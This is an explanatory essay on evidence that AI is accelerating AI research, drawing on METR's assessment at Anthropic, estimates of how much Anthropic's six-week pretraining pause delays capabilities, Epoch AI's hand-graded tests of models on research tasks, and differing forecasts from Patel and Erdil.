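To study how much AI research assistants accelerate AI R&D, METR staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewing employees and examining private data on benchmarks, training compute and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so its conclusions are hard for outsiders to check.

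METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the main estimate that scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

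The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate under reasonable alternative methods, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR offers two explanations for that lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

The acceleration is also hard to see from outside the AI companies. Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the record of public models alone could still be described as a single jump followed by a return to the old rate of progress. That description does not fit once Anthropic's unreleased models are included. A forecaster who relies on released models may therefore learn of a change in the trend months late.

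For a hardware-only forecast, the finding means that the same growth in compute now produces more progress each year. Suppose such a forecast puts some ability four years away at the 2024–2025 rate:

| Speed relative to 2024–2025 | Years until the ability arrives |
|---|---|
| 1.1× | 3.6 |
| 1.4× | 2.9 |
| 1.9× | 2.1 |
| 2.9× | 1.4 |

These dates assume that the speedup stays constant. The ability would arrive sooner if better models keep making research faster, and later if researchers run short of chips for experiments. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks. But staff using Anthropic's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as without AI, while the pace of progress only doubled. Either they overestimated how much AI helped, or something other than their own work limits progress.

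OpenAI attributes more of its own acceleration to hardware. Pachocki says the steep fall in its pretraining loss in 2026 came mostly from long-term research and investment in compute, with a smaller part from automation. The two companies may differ, but Pachocki's statement is about pretraining loss and METR's estimate is about benchmark scores after all phases of training, so both could be accurate for either company.

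### Why a six-week delay might cost only days

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. He called this "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated a much smaller effect on the technology. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) puts the median delay to dangerous capabilities at 2 to 3 days, and thinks the group's model slightly underestimates the delay.

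The estimate is so low because the delay stops only one training run. Anthropic's staff can keep improving algorithms and later phases of training with the models they already have. When pretraining starts, they can apply what they have learned. Anthropic loses only the extra help that the new model would have given its researchers during those six weeks.

A simplified calculation gives a sense of the size. If the new model would make research k times as fast as it is now, then

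delay = 42 days × (1 − 1/k)

With k = 1.06, a 6 percent speedup, the delay is 2.4 days, and with k = 2 it is 21 days. This formula is an illustration, not the AI Futures Project's model, but it shows that the delay depends on how much better the next model would be at research. One upgrade took OpenAI's models from evaluation problems to groundbreaking mathematics, so a large jump is possible. Amodei expects continuing research to make up for some but not all of the delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

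A shorter delay can have a larger effect if it recurs with every model. Anthropic has also committed to waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that doing this with every model would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model and finds that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months. The total delay exceeds 60 days because each generation of models arrives later, which also delays its use in developing the next.

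All these figures come from one family of models, so they do not independently support one another. They also depend on the assumption that research done by AI is already an important source of progress. If it were not, delaying a large training run would matter more, because the run itself would be the main source of new capabilities.

### Tasks that are hard to grade

METR's doubling applies to well-specified tasks, and most benchmarks have answers that a program can check. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI instead gave six recent models tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand. None of the models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task, although two Claude models analyzed a data center as well as a contractor would.

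GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent of Epoch AI's standard and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, even though the two models are roughly tied on the capabilities index. The index therefore does not reflect a difference that an employer would notice. On research tasks, the models tended to keep their first attempt, reuse existing ideas and overlook the most important findings. These are serious weaknesses for automated AI research, though the tasks came from one organization and the graders had written the standard themselves.

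In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between verifiable tasks and open-ended ones. Reinforcement learning is a plausible cause, since a developer can reward a correct proof automatically but needs an expert's judgment to reward a good research question. Kapoor and his coauthors expect AI to keep improving quickly but think that people and organizations will adapt more slowly, which will limit how fast it changes society. If they are right, someone who forecasts benchmark scores accurately could still predict economic effects years too early.

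### Patel's and Erdil's dates

Informed people still disagree widely, as two forecasts from November 2026 show. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expected AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, Patel had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. The researcher Ege Erdil, in a debate on Patel's podcast, gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median forecast for full automation was 2040.

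The ten-year gap between 2030 and 2040 makes the disagreement look larger than it is, because full automation is a harder milestone than matching the best experts. Erdil gave a 20 percent probability on a question closer to Patel's, but for a slightly earlier date, and Patel gave no probability.

Patel changed his mind largely because AI improved so quickly at mathematics. Whether AI will improve as quickly at AI research depends partly on hardware. A computer can check a formal proof with little computation, but showing that a new training method works at scale may take a large experiment. Pachocki accepts that deep learning relies more on experiments than mathematics does. But he points out that researchers have overlooked simple insights for years, and he thinks a similar burst of discoveries in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. AI could find such simple insights with the chips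 developers already have, but if most of the remaining discoveries need large experiments, the supply of chips will limit how fast even a very capable AI researcher can work.
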